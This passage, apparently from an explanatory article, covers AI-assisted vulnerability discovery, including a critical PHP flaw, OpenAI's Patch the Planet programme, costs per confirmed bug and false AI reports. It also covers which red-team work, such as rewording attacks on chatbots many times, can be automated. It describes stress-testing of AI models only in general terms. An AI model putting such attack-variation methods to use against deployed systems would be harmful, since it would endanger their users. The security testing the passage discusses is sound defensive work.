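The discoveries still required a lot of human work. Austin at first wondered whether the tool had made a mistake and checked the result himself, according to Fakti's *Dropped out of school at 13, he discovered a critical PHP vulnerability* (2026). Tzadik also suspected a mistake. Financiarul's *O eroare PHP descoperită cu AI a dus la oprirea preventivă* (2026) reports that Wiz's agent could not correctly explain how the vulnerability worked, and researchers spent days understanding and reproducing it. About 15 people then worked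 for several weeks to find the common cause and prepare a fix.

The case shows that experts with AI can find serious vulnerabilities that years of human review had missed. It doesn't show how often they succeed, or what an equally skilled team would have found without AI in the same weeks. The search also wasn't exhaustive, since PHP's developers announced a related flaw in the newly repaired versions two days after the October fixes.

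### Which work people can hand over

Software can already take over much of a red team's repetitive work. It can rewrite an attack in hundreds of ways, try each one many times, and make a first search of a large program for vulnerabilities. This is often cheap. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's test, the cost per confirmed vulnerability ranged from about one cent to $2.90, depending on the model. A company can therefore afford to run several models more than once, and its human testers don't have to spend their days rewording the same prompt.

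AI can also do much of the work of turning a suspected vulnerability into a working attack, as it did with PHP, but an expert still has to direct it and check the result. Austin warned that no model finds every bug "with simple prompts", and both PHP teams consisted of skilled security researchers. A company without such people might get the same report from an agent and dismiss it as a mistake.

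Checking may even become a larger part of the job. Calif's audit was part of Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that looks for flaws in open-source software. The programme's engineers found hundreds of bugs across 19 projects in its first week, according to *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) by the security company Trail of Bits. Trail of Bits also warned that AI was flooding the volunteers and staff who maintain such software with reports, many of them convincing but false. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, security engineers review the findings before passing them on.

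Even a genuine flaw may not need immediate attention. Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, said in *"Tech debt coming due"* (Khaleej Times, 2026) that many AI-reported flaws were either not real or in software that never connects to the internet. Someone who knows how an organisation uses its software has to decide which reports matter.

None of these results justifies replacing the people a company recruits for their professional knowledge or personal experience. A tester can often prove that code is vulnerable by carrying out the attack, but there may be no similar way to prove that a chatbot's answer is harmful. Even if a program sends a tenant-advice chatbot questions about eviction in a thousand different styles, a housing lawyer may be the only person who notices that every answer gives the wrong deadline for an appeal.
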